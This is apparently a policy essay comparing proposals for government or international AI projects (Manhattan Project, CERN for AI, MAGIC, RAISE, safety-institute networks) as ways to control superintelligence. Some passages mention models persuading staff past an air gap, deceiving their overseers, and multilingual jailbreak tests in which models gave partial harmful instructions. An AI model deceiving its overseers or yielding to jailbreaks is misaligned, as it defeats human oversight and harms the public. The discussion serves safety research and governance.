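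Hammond accepts that the experiment might create a superintelligence. He argues that if alignment is as hard as the pessimists fear, either we are dead anyway or the project will find solid grounds for stopping all development. The "dead anyway" half is weak because it assumes that somebody else would have built the same system. His plan is to build it years before anyone else would find it worthwhile, and researchers might have solved alignment in those years. A government model slightly ahead of the market could reveal faults in time to correct them, but the danger grows the further ahead it gets. An air gap would help, and would have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face in July 2026, but it would not stop a model from persuading the people who work with it.

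Staying ahead of the market has also become far more expensive. Hammond compared an upper estimate of $200 million for training GPT-4 with the Manhattan Project's $24 billion in current dollars, and thought several billion would be enough to push models to their limits. Two years later, *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) said that training a model might cost $100 billion by 2027. That is about 0.4% of American GDP, the historical peak rate, so a year of spending at that rate would pay for one such model.

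### A race under the same name

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, issued 32 recommendations. The first, according to the news site MeriTalk, was for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". This definition is closer to superintelligence than most definitions of AGI are.

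Both plans would put public money into the world's most powerful models. Hammond wanted to find out whether anyone could control such models, whereas the commission wanted the United States to have them first. The difference would matter most if a model did something alarming, because leaders who believe they are in a race have a reason to continue development.

Neither plan had displaced private development by late 2026. Companies still trained the leading models and ran their own security tests on them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 partly matched Hammond's middle tier. It required developers to notify the government before training any model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the order never specified which tests to run, and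 President Trump revoked it in January 2025. As for the commission's race, Chessen and Martell conceded that any large national programme might seem unrealistic while the administration was trying to shrink the federal government.

### Where the comparison fails

In about 2019, Martin and Halina listed five differences between AI and the Manhattan Project. The first two, the lack of a theory and the lack of a well-defined problem, still apply to alignment. The other three concern people, money and fear.

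They observe that many of the world's best physicists had come to the United States as refugees from Europe, and the war allowed the government to put nearly all of them to work on one goal. AI experts today work for competing companies, and few would welcome a move to a remote laboratory under military secrecy. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government might compel companies to take part under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make them accept defence contracts, though lawyers dispute how far that power extends.

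Martin and Halina doubted that any single AI project would approach the Manhattan Project's $30 billion. That argument is out of date, because the $100 billion model would cost more than three times as much. They also thought that concern about AI was weaker than the fear of a Nazi bomb had been. Researchers who put the chance of extinction at 10% or more would presumably disagree.

Fear is a risky basis for a programme, however. The German bomb project was nowhere near success. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed mistaken estimates of their rivals' progress for the project's lack of caution, which included accepting a small risk that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. She sees a similar overreaction in January 2025, when an impressive model from the Chinese company DeepSeek caused panic and a fall in American technology shares. Later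 analysis suggested that the model's performance was predictable from existing trends.

Martin and Halina also find one strong similarity. Scientists at the University of Chicago warned in the Franck Report that using the bomb would start an arms race and make international control harder, but the government used it anyway. If a safety project along Hammond's lines built the world's strongest model, the researchers who had asked for it would probably have little say in what the government did next.

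### How rivals would respond

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rival states to sabotage a national AGI project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In Hastings-Woodhouse's summary, a rival would start with espionage and cyberattacks and escalate if those failed. She advises any American project to prepare for a nuclear-armed state that threatens to strike because it believes the project is about to give the United States a decisive advantage.

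Hammond could answer that a safety project threatens nobody, but a rival would have trouble telling it from a project that does. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but in a data centre they would find no physical trace that separates permitted computations from forbidden ones. Hammond also wants to keep the strongest models in top-secret facilities. To Beijing, his project and the commission's would look much the same. On the other hand, sabotage can deter a project only if the rival knows roughly how far it has got, and the Allies' mistake about Germany suggests that states are bad at judging this.

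### Apollo instead

Chessen and Martell would keep the scale of a crash programme but make it public and civilian. They argue that a secret military project would concentrate power and frighten people, much as the association with weapons turned the public against nuclear energy. They expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology whose value depends on how widely a country uses it, rather than a "wonder weapon" that wins by existing. A contest in building data centres and power stations might also favour China, which planned to build 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035.

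Their programme would help schools and small businesses use AI, develop civilian applications, and expand the country's energy supply and data infrastructure. It would pay for technical approaches that companies neglect, fund research on safety and security, and use diplomacy to avoid a dangerous escalation with China. The plan has a serious drawback as a way of reducing existential risk, because safety research is only one of its seven objectives and several of the others would speed up AI. It also looks more like the energy programme than like Apollo, because it has so many goals and private users for most of its results.

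Apollo was not especially peaceful either. According to Lambright, its rationales were pride, prestige and Cold War competition. In 1963 President Kennedy suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union might cooperate in space instead of competing. Members of Congress who wanted to cut NASA's budget reacted badly, and the agency received a much smaller increase than it had requested.

### Whether alignment is one problem

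Friederich and Dung, writing in *Mind & Language*, object to the idea of alignment on which such a programme would rest. They argue that people who talk of "solving the alignment problem" often adopt a "Manhattan project framing", which makes five assumptions about alignment: that it is binary, so a system either has it or lacks it; that it is a natural kind, like a chemical element, rather than a label for an assortment of properties; that it is mainly a technical and scientific problem; that it is realistically achievable; and that researchers can clearly operationalise it, or turn it into something they can measure. Any of these assumptions may be false, and they worry that together the assumptions could push society into developing and deploying AI faster than is responsible. A government that expected its scientists to finish alignment in three years, for example, would have less reason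 to restrain AI companies in the meantime.

Großmann (2026) goes further in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, arguing that people do not have stable, identifiable values for a system to match and that any version of the alignment problem precise enough to state is unsolvable. He adds that aligning individual systems would still leave the dangers that arise when many people and machines interact. He therefore regards safety as permanent work. A reader of the forum post *why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* defends a narrower, technical sense of "solving" that leaves open whose wishes the system should follow, but concedes that this sense is "arguably useless".

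A crash programme could address some of this criticism by setting graded targets, such as the share of known failures that a method corrects, and by pursuing rival approaches in parallel, as the army did with uranium and plutonium. NASA considered three routes to the moon before it chose one. But the army and NASA were comparing ways to reach a goal that everyone could identify. Rival approaches to alignment may have different goals, and a director with a deadline would be under pressure to declare that one of them had succeeded.

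### Safety features and the delay they would cause

In January 1967 a fire in an Apollo spacecraft on the launch pad killed three astronauts. A contractor had warned of the danger, but the manager responsible had not acted. Lambright also describes a 1965 report criticising the company that built the spacecraft. The criticism grew milder at each level of management, and Webb did not know the report existed. NASA redesigned the spacecraft and flew again, but people may not get a second attempt after losing control of a superintelligence.

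Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the American government should run a single AGI project, but she proposes seven safety features in case it does. She begins with the problem NASA had. Technical teams would have to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after every set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous capabilities. Staff could dissent anonymously through a representative, and a panel would have to resolve the disagreement. For emergencies she recommends a version of CRITIC, a system for urgent intelligence that in its first year cut the time messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

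Second, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. Longer halts would need approval from more senior people. Third, Congress would give binding powers to a board of technical experts, whereas the four physicists consulted on the use of the atomic bomb only advised the government. The developers would have to show the board a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. They would have to do this before and after a model's main training, before its use inside the project, and before it received any new access. A supermajority of the board would have to accept the safety case.

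The fourth feature is a pair of independent teams, one to audit the project's safety work and one to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage. Fifth, a separate division would track other countries' progress and plan for crises. Hastings-Woodhouse wants this separation because the developers might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster. Sixth, a research group outside the secret part of the project would develop ways to verify an international agreement, including chips that block forbidden computations. Seventh, a plan for automated research would set a hard limit on how much AI may speed up the work, since a thirtyfold acceleration could require thirty times as many hours of human review.

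Most of this would take little time. If each of the four reviews took three weeks, for example, they would delay a model by twelve weeks. The safety case could take much longer, because nobody can yet write a full one for models much more advanced than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore expects pauses, and accepts that following her rules would delay AGI until researchers make the necessary breakthroughs. She does not estimate the length of the delay, which depends on how fast alignment research can go. A project that followed her rules might finish a year late, or it might never finish.

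A national project could bear such a delay more easily than a company. A company that pauses may lose its place to a competitor, and Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was pulling ahead. A single project could apply one set of thresholds to all frontier work in the country, particularly if the government had reserved most of the compute for itself. The thresholds would not bind developers abroad, so Hastings-Woodhouse proposes telling China about the pause, providing verifiable evidence of the danger if possible, and seeking a treaty. American leaders would find this hard to do if they had asked Congress to fund the project in order to beat China.

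## One international laboratory on the model of CERN

Several countries would jointly own the work of an international laboratory, so its rules could bind developers that a national project cannot. The usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. According to Chatham House, a London policy institute, governments founded it in 1954 to pool expertise and resources for fundamental research on a scale that no single country could afford.

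The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first proposed a "CERN for AI" in 2017. He still favours the idea in *A CERN for AI and the global governance*, and wants the laboratory to work on safety. Many others have adopted the phrase, with different meanings. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five concepts. Wright complains in *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping* that it is often unclear whether the goal is safety or capabilities.

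### How CERN works

Twelve European states founded CERN by treaty, and it had 25 members by 2025. Each member has one vote on the governing council and sends two delegates, one from its government and one from its scientific community. The council sets the programme and budget and appoints a director-general to run the laboratory.

Members contribute roughly in proportion to their national income and together pay about 1.2 billion Swiss francs (some $1.5 billion) a year. Hoos and Irgens, who lead a confederation of European AI laboratories called Cairne, credit the treaty with making this money stable enough for projects that last decades. CERN still lacks settled funding for the much larger collider it wants to build, although the scientific case is settled, according to *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* (Feresin, 2026).

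CERN has only about 2,500 staff, many of them engineers and technicians who build and run the accelerators. More than 10,000 visiting scientists do most of the research. Their home universities and institutes pay their salaries, and the scientists return with what they have learned. The treaty forbids CERN to do work for military purposes and requires it to make its results generally available.

Unlike the treaty, the council and the shared contributions, CERN's practice of publishing its results and hosting visiting scientists depends on what the laboratory studies. Discoveries such as the Higgs boson have no commercial or military use, so a member loses little when a rival reads the results. A visitor to an AI laboratory could go home with a method worth billions of dollars, or with the weights of a model that can break into computer networks. Hoos and Irgens count the flow of knowledge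 back to the member states among CERN's strengths, but at a laboratory that built the most advanced AI, much of that flow would be a security breach.

The lack of a market also explains why physicists gather in one place. No company wants a particle accelerator 27 kilometres around, so physicists have to share one. In AI, companies already own the largest computers and pay researchers far more than a public laboratory normally can.

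Nuclear physics had obvious military value in 1954, so CERN's founders limited the laboratory to fundamental research. An AI laboratory could similarly limit itself to safety research, but safety research is harder to separate from work that makes AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, was developed as a safety technique but also made language models more useful as products. Limiting CERN to fundamental research has not kept it entirely out of politics either. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, CERN let its cooperation agreement with Russia lapse in 2024.

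### ITER, where the members wanted the technology

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed its founding agreement in 2006, 21 years after the American and Soviet leaders first endorsed the idea. The members expected to start the reactor in 2016. Under a schedule its managers presented in 2024, research will begin in 2034, and the reactor will not run on its full fusion fuel until 2039.

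The members contribute mostly components rather than cash, because fusion could become a lucrative industry and each member wanted its own companies to learn how to build the parts. South Korea and Europe, for example, make different sections of the same vacuum vessel, and the first sections to arrive were so misshapen at the edges that they needed lengthy repairs before they could be welded together. A director has limited power over factories that work for seven different members. Some of the delay would have happened anyway, because nobody had built such a machine before.

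Members of an AI laboratory would also want data centres and contracts at home. The laboratory could reduce this problem by collecting money from members and letting a director spend it, as CERN mostly does. A safety laboratory is also easier to divide among countries than a reactor, because research groups can work on separate questions without having to build parts that fit together to the millimetre, though a single enormous training run would be harder to divide.

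Even at CERN's pace, an international AI laboratory may start too late. The physicist Louis de Broglie made the first official proposal for a European laboratory in 1949, the treaty took effect in 1954, and the first accelerator started in 1957. If superintelligence were ten years away, an AI laboratory that also took eight years to start work would have two years left for research.

### Three laboratories with one name

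*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a laboratory that does only safety research. It would study companies' models under agreements with them. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) goes much further and proposes a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, as the only body in the world that may build the most advanced AI. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, proposes that companies and countries pool their resources in a civilian project that would first work on security and safety and then develop superhuman AI.

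| | Safety laboratory (Ho and colleagues) | MAGIC (Miotti and Wasil) | Pooled project (Brundage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | At first, governments, companies and civil groups that take the risk seriously; later, as many countries as possible | The states that sign | The United States and close allies first, then ideally every country |
| Control | Not necessarily governments alone | An international body under democratic oversight | Governments, companies and the public, with wider consent for bigger decisions |
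| Model access | Company models, by agreement | Its own models, with no competitors | The members' models, then one or a few joint systems |
| Security | Limited membership, separate compartments, graded access | Closed site, isolated network, security clearances | Hardened chips and data centres before any pooling of capabilities |
| Benefits | Public safety findings; cheap licences for members on other inventions | Worldwide distribution of the benefits of safe AI | Remote access, weaker copies of the models, and solutions to shared problems |

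Ho and colleagues hope that an international project's prestige, compute and engineers would attract researchers who would not otherwise work on safety. They would give researchers access suited to their work. Those who design tests or attack a model to find faults can often work through an ordinary online connection to it. Those who study its internal workings need the weights and the design, but they may not need the newest model, which companies most want to protect.

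Miotti and Wasil avoid such negotiations by taking frontier development away from the companies. A global limit on computing power would stop anyone outside MAGIC from building comparable systems, so its scientists could study how to control AI without the pressure of a race. They could build something more powerful once they and world leaders had compelling evidence that it was safe. MAGIC would also run an emergency system to detect a rising danger, alert officials and halt the training or use of a model. Regulators would hold regular drills and measure how long a halt took. The forum post *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear* describes a further restriction, under which MAGIC would share a breakthrough only after showing that it was safe. A reader replies that the plan lacks the consent of the major countries and companies, which seems right.

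A related plan, the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024), pairs one facility for all frontier training runs with a separate agency that monitors compliance. This separation has the advantage that the people who build the models do not also police everyone else. Only countries that made a verifiable commitment to safe practices could accumulate large amounts of compute, and the facility would share its models with them under the agency's supervision.

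Brundage starts from the way talent is scattered. The best security engineer and the best safety engineer each work for one project, and it may not be the project with the most dangerous model. His plan has four steps:

1. Design and build chips and data centres that even the most capable attackers could not rob or tamper with.
2. Speed up safety research and agree on a plan for building stronger systems. Companies would test one another's models, and outside scientists would study the leading ones on site or through special connections.
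3. Combine compute, staff and secret methods to take AI well beyond human intelligence.
4. Distribute the benefits, in some cases by giving away weaker models and in others by letting people use the strongest one remotely.

To get started, one company might commit 1% of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%, so that nobody would have to take a large risk at any one step. The parties could also sign a contract that takes effect only once enough of them have joined. Early on, Brundage would bring in countries that matter to the chip supply chain, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and he would not leave China out for long.

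In the third step, the project would deliberately research how to make AI more capable. Brundage expects this to speed up progress, partly because the project would move compute from automated safety research to automated capability research. He calls it the most dangerous step if done carelessly, but thinks even a fairly reckless version might be safer than the present race. Whether he is right depends on the second step, in which experts and the public would agree on how much risk to accept. As an example of a possible limit, he gives a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe for each new level of capability. AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe is 10%, which is 100,000 times as high, so a project that took such a limit seriously might never begin the third step.

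### The European attempt

In July 2024, while seeking a second term as president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen promised a "CERN for AI", according to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*. *CERN for AI*, by the Brussels think tank International Centre for Future Generations, called for a laboratory whose core mission would be the scientific problem of trustworthy AI, and estimated its cost at €30–35 billion over three years.

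The think tank followed this with a detailed design, *Building CERN for AI*. Networks of universities and companies across Europe would do some of the research, and the laboratory's own staff would do the sensitive work in secure facilities. A board of representatives from the member countries would control strategy, with advice from two independent panels of experts, but would stay out of daily management. Companies could contribute money and advice but would have no executive power. The founders would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to sensitive models, while partial members would pay less and join only the less sensitive work.

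The laboratory would restrict access to its models more tightly as they became more dangerous. Anyone could download the early ones. Later, only vetted companies would receive the weights, under licence. The laboratory would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and let customers send questions to them through a system it ran.

The paper rejects CERN's legal form because a new treaty would take too long. It favors a joint undertaking, a type of public-private body under EU law. EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, has this form and started work ten months after it was proposed. But European auditors found that EuroHPC had missed its recruitment target and had only 36 staff.

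This plan covers safety more fully than most European ones, but its supporters rely heavily on economic arguments when they address the Commission. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, the same think tank says that world-leading trustworthy models could win the EU a share of the market worth several trillion euros. A laboratory with that aim would face pressure to release products, as companies do.

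The Commission built something much smaller. Von der Leyen told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that she wanted to replicate CERN's success. When Swissinfo asked whether Switzerland, CERN's host country, could take part, a spokeswoman answered that the initiative was normally for EU countries and the reference to CERN was symbolic (*Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*). In October the Commission announced pilot projects for a "virtual institute" called the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE). EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) described it as the envisioned CERN for AI.

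The European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* (2025) gives the pilot's budget as €107 million, about a third of 1% of what the think tank had asked for. A further €600 million would buy researchers time in planned "gigafactories" (very large AI data centres), according to InfoCom's *Νέα ευρωπαϊκή πρωτοβουλία για την επιτάχυνση των επιστημονικών ανακαλύψεων μέσω ΤΝ* (2025). Together the two sums are only about 2% of the think tank's estimate.

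RAISE was still in its pilot phase in June 2026, when the Commission began looking for members of an academic advisory board, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026). In October the Commission opened three online platforms and invited companies and foundations to pledge money, compute or software. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* lists Nvidia, Google DeepMind and the French company Mistral among the first to pledge. Google's offer included $3 million in cloud credits for up to 200 researchers, according to BOL News' *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud offer $3 million in AI resources*. That averages $15,000 each if all 200 places are filled.

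CERN itself has agreed with Mistral to build Flare, an AI model that learns from billions of simulated particle collisions and could replace some of the specialised programs physicists use to identify particles. CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* reports that the partners disclosed neither a budget nor a timetable. Flare has no evident connection to the control of superintelligence, though it may be very useful to physicists.

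Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of "playing with words". They list six features that made CERN work, and RAISE lacks at least five of them. RAISE is a Commission programme rather than a treaty organisation. It depends on the Commission and accepts help from industry, whereas CERN is independent and publicly funded. It has advisers and a forum for coordination with governments, but no council where each member has a political and a scientific delegate. Its money comes from grant calls and voluntary pledges, with no treaty to guarantee long-term funding. It has no central site. It partly has the sixth feature, the exchange of scientists, because €75 million will support research and doctoral networks.

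Their complaint is about RAISE's form, and they want the laboratory mainly so that Europe stops depending on American technology. RAISE also lacks a safety mission, which matters more for existential risk. The Commission gives better cancer treatment, environmental solutions and earthquake prediction as examples of its purpose. One part of RAISE studies AI itself, but according to the call for proposals in Ideal-ist's *Apply AI*, this research is meant to advance core AI capabilities. Some of the projects may make AI more reliable, but Europe could give RAISE all six of CERN's features without making superintelligence any safer.

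### What CERN's budget would buy

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. CERN's yearly budget is about 0.2% of that. The think tank's European laboratory would cost roughly €10–12 billion a year, or less than 2%. The comparison shows which kinds of laboratory governments could afford on their own, although it exaggerates the gap in research spending because the companies also use their data centres to serve customers.

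A safety laboratory with CERN's budget could employ all of the field's 600 or so full-time researchers. They would cost about $180 million a year at $150 an hour, the cost of a human researcher in Anthropic's August study, leaving more than $1.3 billion for compute and engineers. Companies pay the best researchers much more than $150 an hour, but the laboratory could pay several times that rate and still have money for experiments.

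If a single frontier model costs $100 billion to train, as Chessen and Martell expected by 2027, paying for it would take 67 years of CERN's budget. The whole budget of the European proposal would cover about a third of the cost. AI chips last only about four years on average. If €16 billion of the €25 billion that the think tank set aside for data centres went on chips, replacing them would cost €4 billion a year, around three times CERN's annual budget. A pooled project therefore needs the companies' data centres, which Brundage's version includes. A European project without the leading American companies would probably spend its first years trying to catch up.

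MAGIC would not have to outspend anyone, because nobody else could legally build comparable systems. But investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres expecting companies to keep developing more advanced AI, and they would fight a plan to stop that development, or demand compensation.

### One project, one failure

A single builder would have a large advantage under the formula for risk, because it alone would decide on adoption, so A could approach 1. With a large lead, it could also stop to fix a problem without being overtaken, as a national project could.

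Suppose four companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 19%. A single laboratory could be three times as dangerous as any one company, with a 15% chance, and the world would still be safer. But the companies' risks are not independent, since they use similar methods and learn from one another, so their combined risk would be lower than 19%. The calculation also omits a benefit of competition. If one developer relies on a bad idea, researchers elsewhere may expose it, whereas the management of a single laboratory could suppress the people who disagree.

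Power is the harder problem, because whoever controlled the only superintelligence might control everything else, and a laboratory with no rivals would have no one to restrain it. Brundage answers that where a technology is kept need not determine who makes decisions about it. Many countries govern CERN's machines, for example, and governments impose duties on electricity monopolies. For an AI project, he suggests public input on how the systems behave and broader approval for riskier decisions. He would let randomly chosen citizens make some decisions, partly because a country with its own secret project might otherwise use its vote to delay the others.

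CERN and the power companies are weak evidence for this answer, because no government has a motive to seize a particle collider, and a power company cannot use its monopoly to overthrow the government that regulates it. A council vote would not stop the host country from sending soldiers into the data centre. The project could place its data centres in several countries and design them so that none could run the strongest model alone, but a member might still copy the weights. Brundage is unsure what to do about military AI. He considers leaving it outside the project under separate arms agreements, or letting the project develop defensive weapons, which would make it much less like CERN.

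Security and accountability also conflict. Brundage suggests dividing the project's technical secrets so that no single leaker could give a competitor everything. He also wants staff to be able to expose any false statement by their leaders, which is difficult if few of them can see the whole system. He acknowledges this and would try dividing the secrets on a small scale first.

Brundage also takes the danger of bureaucracy seriously. If every member has to agree, the project may do only what its most reluctant member accepts, and a shared project can stay in trouble for a long time, as ITER has. He therefore wants the founders to discuss in advance how they would close the project down. A treaty that guarantees money for decades, which Hoos and Irgens admire, would make closing it harder.

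The Baruch Plan is also a discouraging precedent. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Brundage concedes that his plan resembles this one and could fail in the same way. He sees two differences. Private companies developed advanced AI, whereas a military project built the bomb, and the supply chain for AI chips has bottlenecks that are hard to reproduce. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only supplier of an essential machine that costs about $100 million. These bottlenecks give governments some leverage. Private development is less clearly an advantage, since companies may be easier to bring together than armies, but both they and governments would have to agree.

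### Borrowed models

A safety laboratory avoids most of the danger of concentrated power because it does not build the strongest systems. But it has to ask companies for access to those systems, and they have good reasons to refuse. Ho and colleagues note that a visiting researcher could copy a model's weights, imitate the model by collecting its answers, or learn enough about the training to reproduce the model. Such a leak would hurt the company's business and might also spread a dangerous technology.

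The proposed remedies are limited membership, strict compartments and access that varies with the task. These would allow much useful work, such as testing a method on an older model before asking a company to try it on its latest. But some failures may appear only in the strongest systems, and a laboratory that received each model a year late would study its faults after the company had trained the next one. The laboratory could also lose access if it published something embarrassing, unless the agreement or the law prevented this.

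Limited membership could also make developers elsewhere less likely to recognise and use the results, which is why Ho and colleagues want many countries to join eventually. But every additional member makes companies and security agencies more reluctant to share models. The laboratory could give all members the findings and only a few people the model weights, but countries outside the inner group would have to trust results they could not fully check.

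Safety researchers are also in short supply. If the laboratory hired the best ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, fewer safety experts would be working close to the most dangerous models. Ho and colleagues suggest joint appointments, which would let researchers keep a position at their company. They are unsure whether a separate laboratory is the best way to do the research. They also consider a body that would develop or buy advanced AI and share it internationally, and note that it could take on the safety work. That would solve the problem of access, but it would make the safety laboratory more like Brundage's project, with the same drawbacks.

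### Research or enforcement

Some campaigners for an AI treaty oppose a CERN for AI. They consider it a distraction that appeals to people because building something together sounds better than banning something. They think the world lacks enforcement and political will, and that more research will supply neither. In their view, governments are likely to fund a new laboratory that trails the leading companies, which would do little for safety. They think it would help to merge the leading companies into one project and pause the race, but they do not expect the companies to agree. They also argue that a safety centre with no authority would leave everyone's incentives unchanged. They would rather have governments agree on red lines, meaning things that no developer may do, and then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

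In the formula, these critics think the problem is A, while the laboratory's supporters think it is S. The critics can point to the recent incidents that known methods would have prevented, but those incidents involved present systems. There is so far no solution for superintelligence, so even a perfectly obedient industry would have nothing to adopt. Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, disagrees with the critics and argues that policymakers have given too little attention to investment in research on AI risk.

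Enforcement also depends on research. An inspector can check how much compute a developer used, but a rule against systems that deceive their overseers needs a test for deception that the system cannot recognise and deliberately pass. The critics reply that political agreements often come before the technical details. In 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and they tightened its limits as the science improved. But in that case scientists could measure both the chemicals and the ozone, and industry could develop substitutes.

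The charge of distraction is strongest against the European project. More than two years after von der Leyen's promise, RAISE had web platforms, grants and corporate pledges but no mission to control advanced AI. The charge is weaker against a safety laboratory like the one Ho and colleagues describe, which would cost little by the standards of the industry and could develop the tests that an inspectorate would need. Governments that wanted red lines could also include a ban on releasing a model if the company refused to let the laboratory's researchers examine it.

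## Public funding for many teams in many countries

Countries can pool research by paying teams to work where they already are and publish what they find, without building a shared laboratory. The usual model is the Human Genome Project, which read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA between 1990 and 2003.

### Dividing the genome

American agencies planned the Human Genome Project to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and slightly under budget. Twenty centres in the United States, Britain, Japan, France, Germany and China did the sequencing.

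The scientists cut the DNA into overlapping pieces of about 150,000 letters, worked out where each piece belonged, and divided the pieces among the centres, so each centre could read its own stretch without waiting for the others. The centres aimed for no more than one error in 10,000 letters, and used the overlaps to fit neighbouring pieces together. In 1996 their leaders also agreed on the Bermuda Principles, under which each centre would publish any assembled stretch longer than 1,000 letters, preferably within 24 hours, so that nobody could hoard data and everyone could see what others had finished.

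In 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter started a company, Celera, which promised to sequence the human genome within three years for about a tenth of the public project's cost. Celera used the public project's data while restricting access to its own. The public funders sped up in response, and the two sides jointly announced rough drafts in June 2000. The economist Heidi Williams later found that Celera's temporary restrictions on the sequences of some genes reduced later research and product development on those genes by 20–30%.

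Alignment research is harder to divide among teams than genome sequencing because nobody knows how all its problems relate to each other. A programme could assign deception to one team and sycophancy to another, but the same feature of training may cause both, and one team's fix may undo the other's. Some steps also can't begin until earlier ones are finished. Partial results may be less useful too. Half a genome helps anyone studying a disease linked to genes in that half, but a method that prevents deception in only half the situations a superintelligence encounters may be of very little use.

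Daily publication would also be riskier. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's AI safety institute has argued for as much openness as possible about evaluations, but would withhold details such as ways around a model's safeguards. Publishing test questions is also a problem, because a model trained on them can score well without having the ability they measure.

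### A network of safety institutes

Testing is easier to divide among countries than alignment research, since one country can test a model in Korean while another tests it in French. Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States have tried this through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which they launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. China is not a member. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) said that the members aimed to advance AI safety, help governments and society understand the risks, and suggest solutions.

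The launch came with more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as fake images and recordings, according to a fact sheet from NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute. Synthetic content is a real problem, but solving it would do little to help us control a superintelligence.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the group's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the change as a new focus on the science behind evaluation. In 2026 the network completed its first best-practice guidance, which covers choosing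 benchmarks, bringing out a model's full capabilities, and making results comparable between evaluators. The new focus is more achievable than the original purpose, but it leaves the search for alignment methods to others.

### What the joint tests found

The network has published three joint tests.

| | Pilot | Languages | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October–November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
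| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | For fraud and leaks, two unnamed models |
| Subject | School maths, reading, questions in 14 languages | Five kinds of harm in ten languages; cybersecurity | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; cybersecurity |
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore for the language tests | Singapore and Britain |

In the pilot, the three lead teams gave the same model the same school maths problems, with eight worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports scores of 96.4% in the United States, 94.8% in Britain and 89.9% in Singapore. When the teams compared their code and logs, they found differences in how their programs extracted the answers and how much text they let the model write. After they corrected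 for these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, which meant that more than 60% of the mistakes it had first attributed to the model had come from its test setup.

On a reading test, the Americans scored the model at 82.7% and the British scored it at 73.3%, and this time neither had made an error. The Americans had let the model reason first and had spent longer improving their instructions. The British score shows what the model does with little help, while the American score shows what it can do when testers work to get the best from it. For dangerous abilities, the American kind of score matters more, because a determined criminal would do the same work. If a law restricted models that scored above 80% on some dangerous task, a gap like this could make the same model legal in one country and illegal in another.

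For the second exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) found that safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, by no more than about 10–15%. The safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's rules. In Cantonese, Malay and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then some of the harmful instructions.

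The third exercise tested agents that could use simulated tools, such as email. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report that the larger model behaved acceptably in 33–57% of the tasks on fraud and leaks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14–35%. The low scores partly reflect incompetence, since an agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by using the tools wrongly. Each language had only 156 tasks and a single run. A pass rate of 46% therefore has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so many of the differences between languages may be due to chance.

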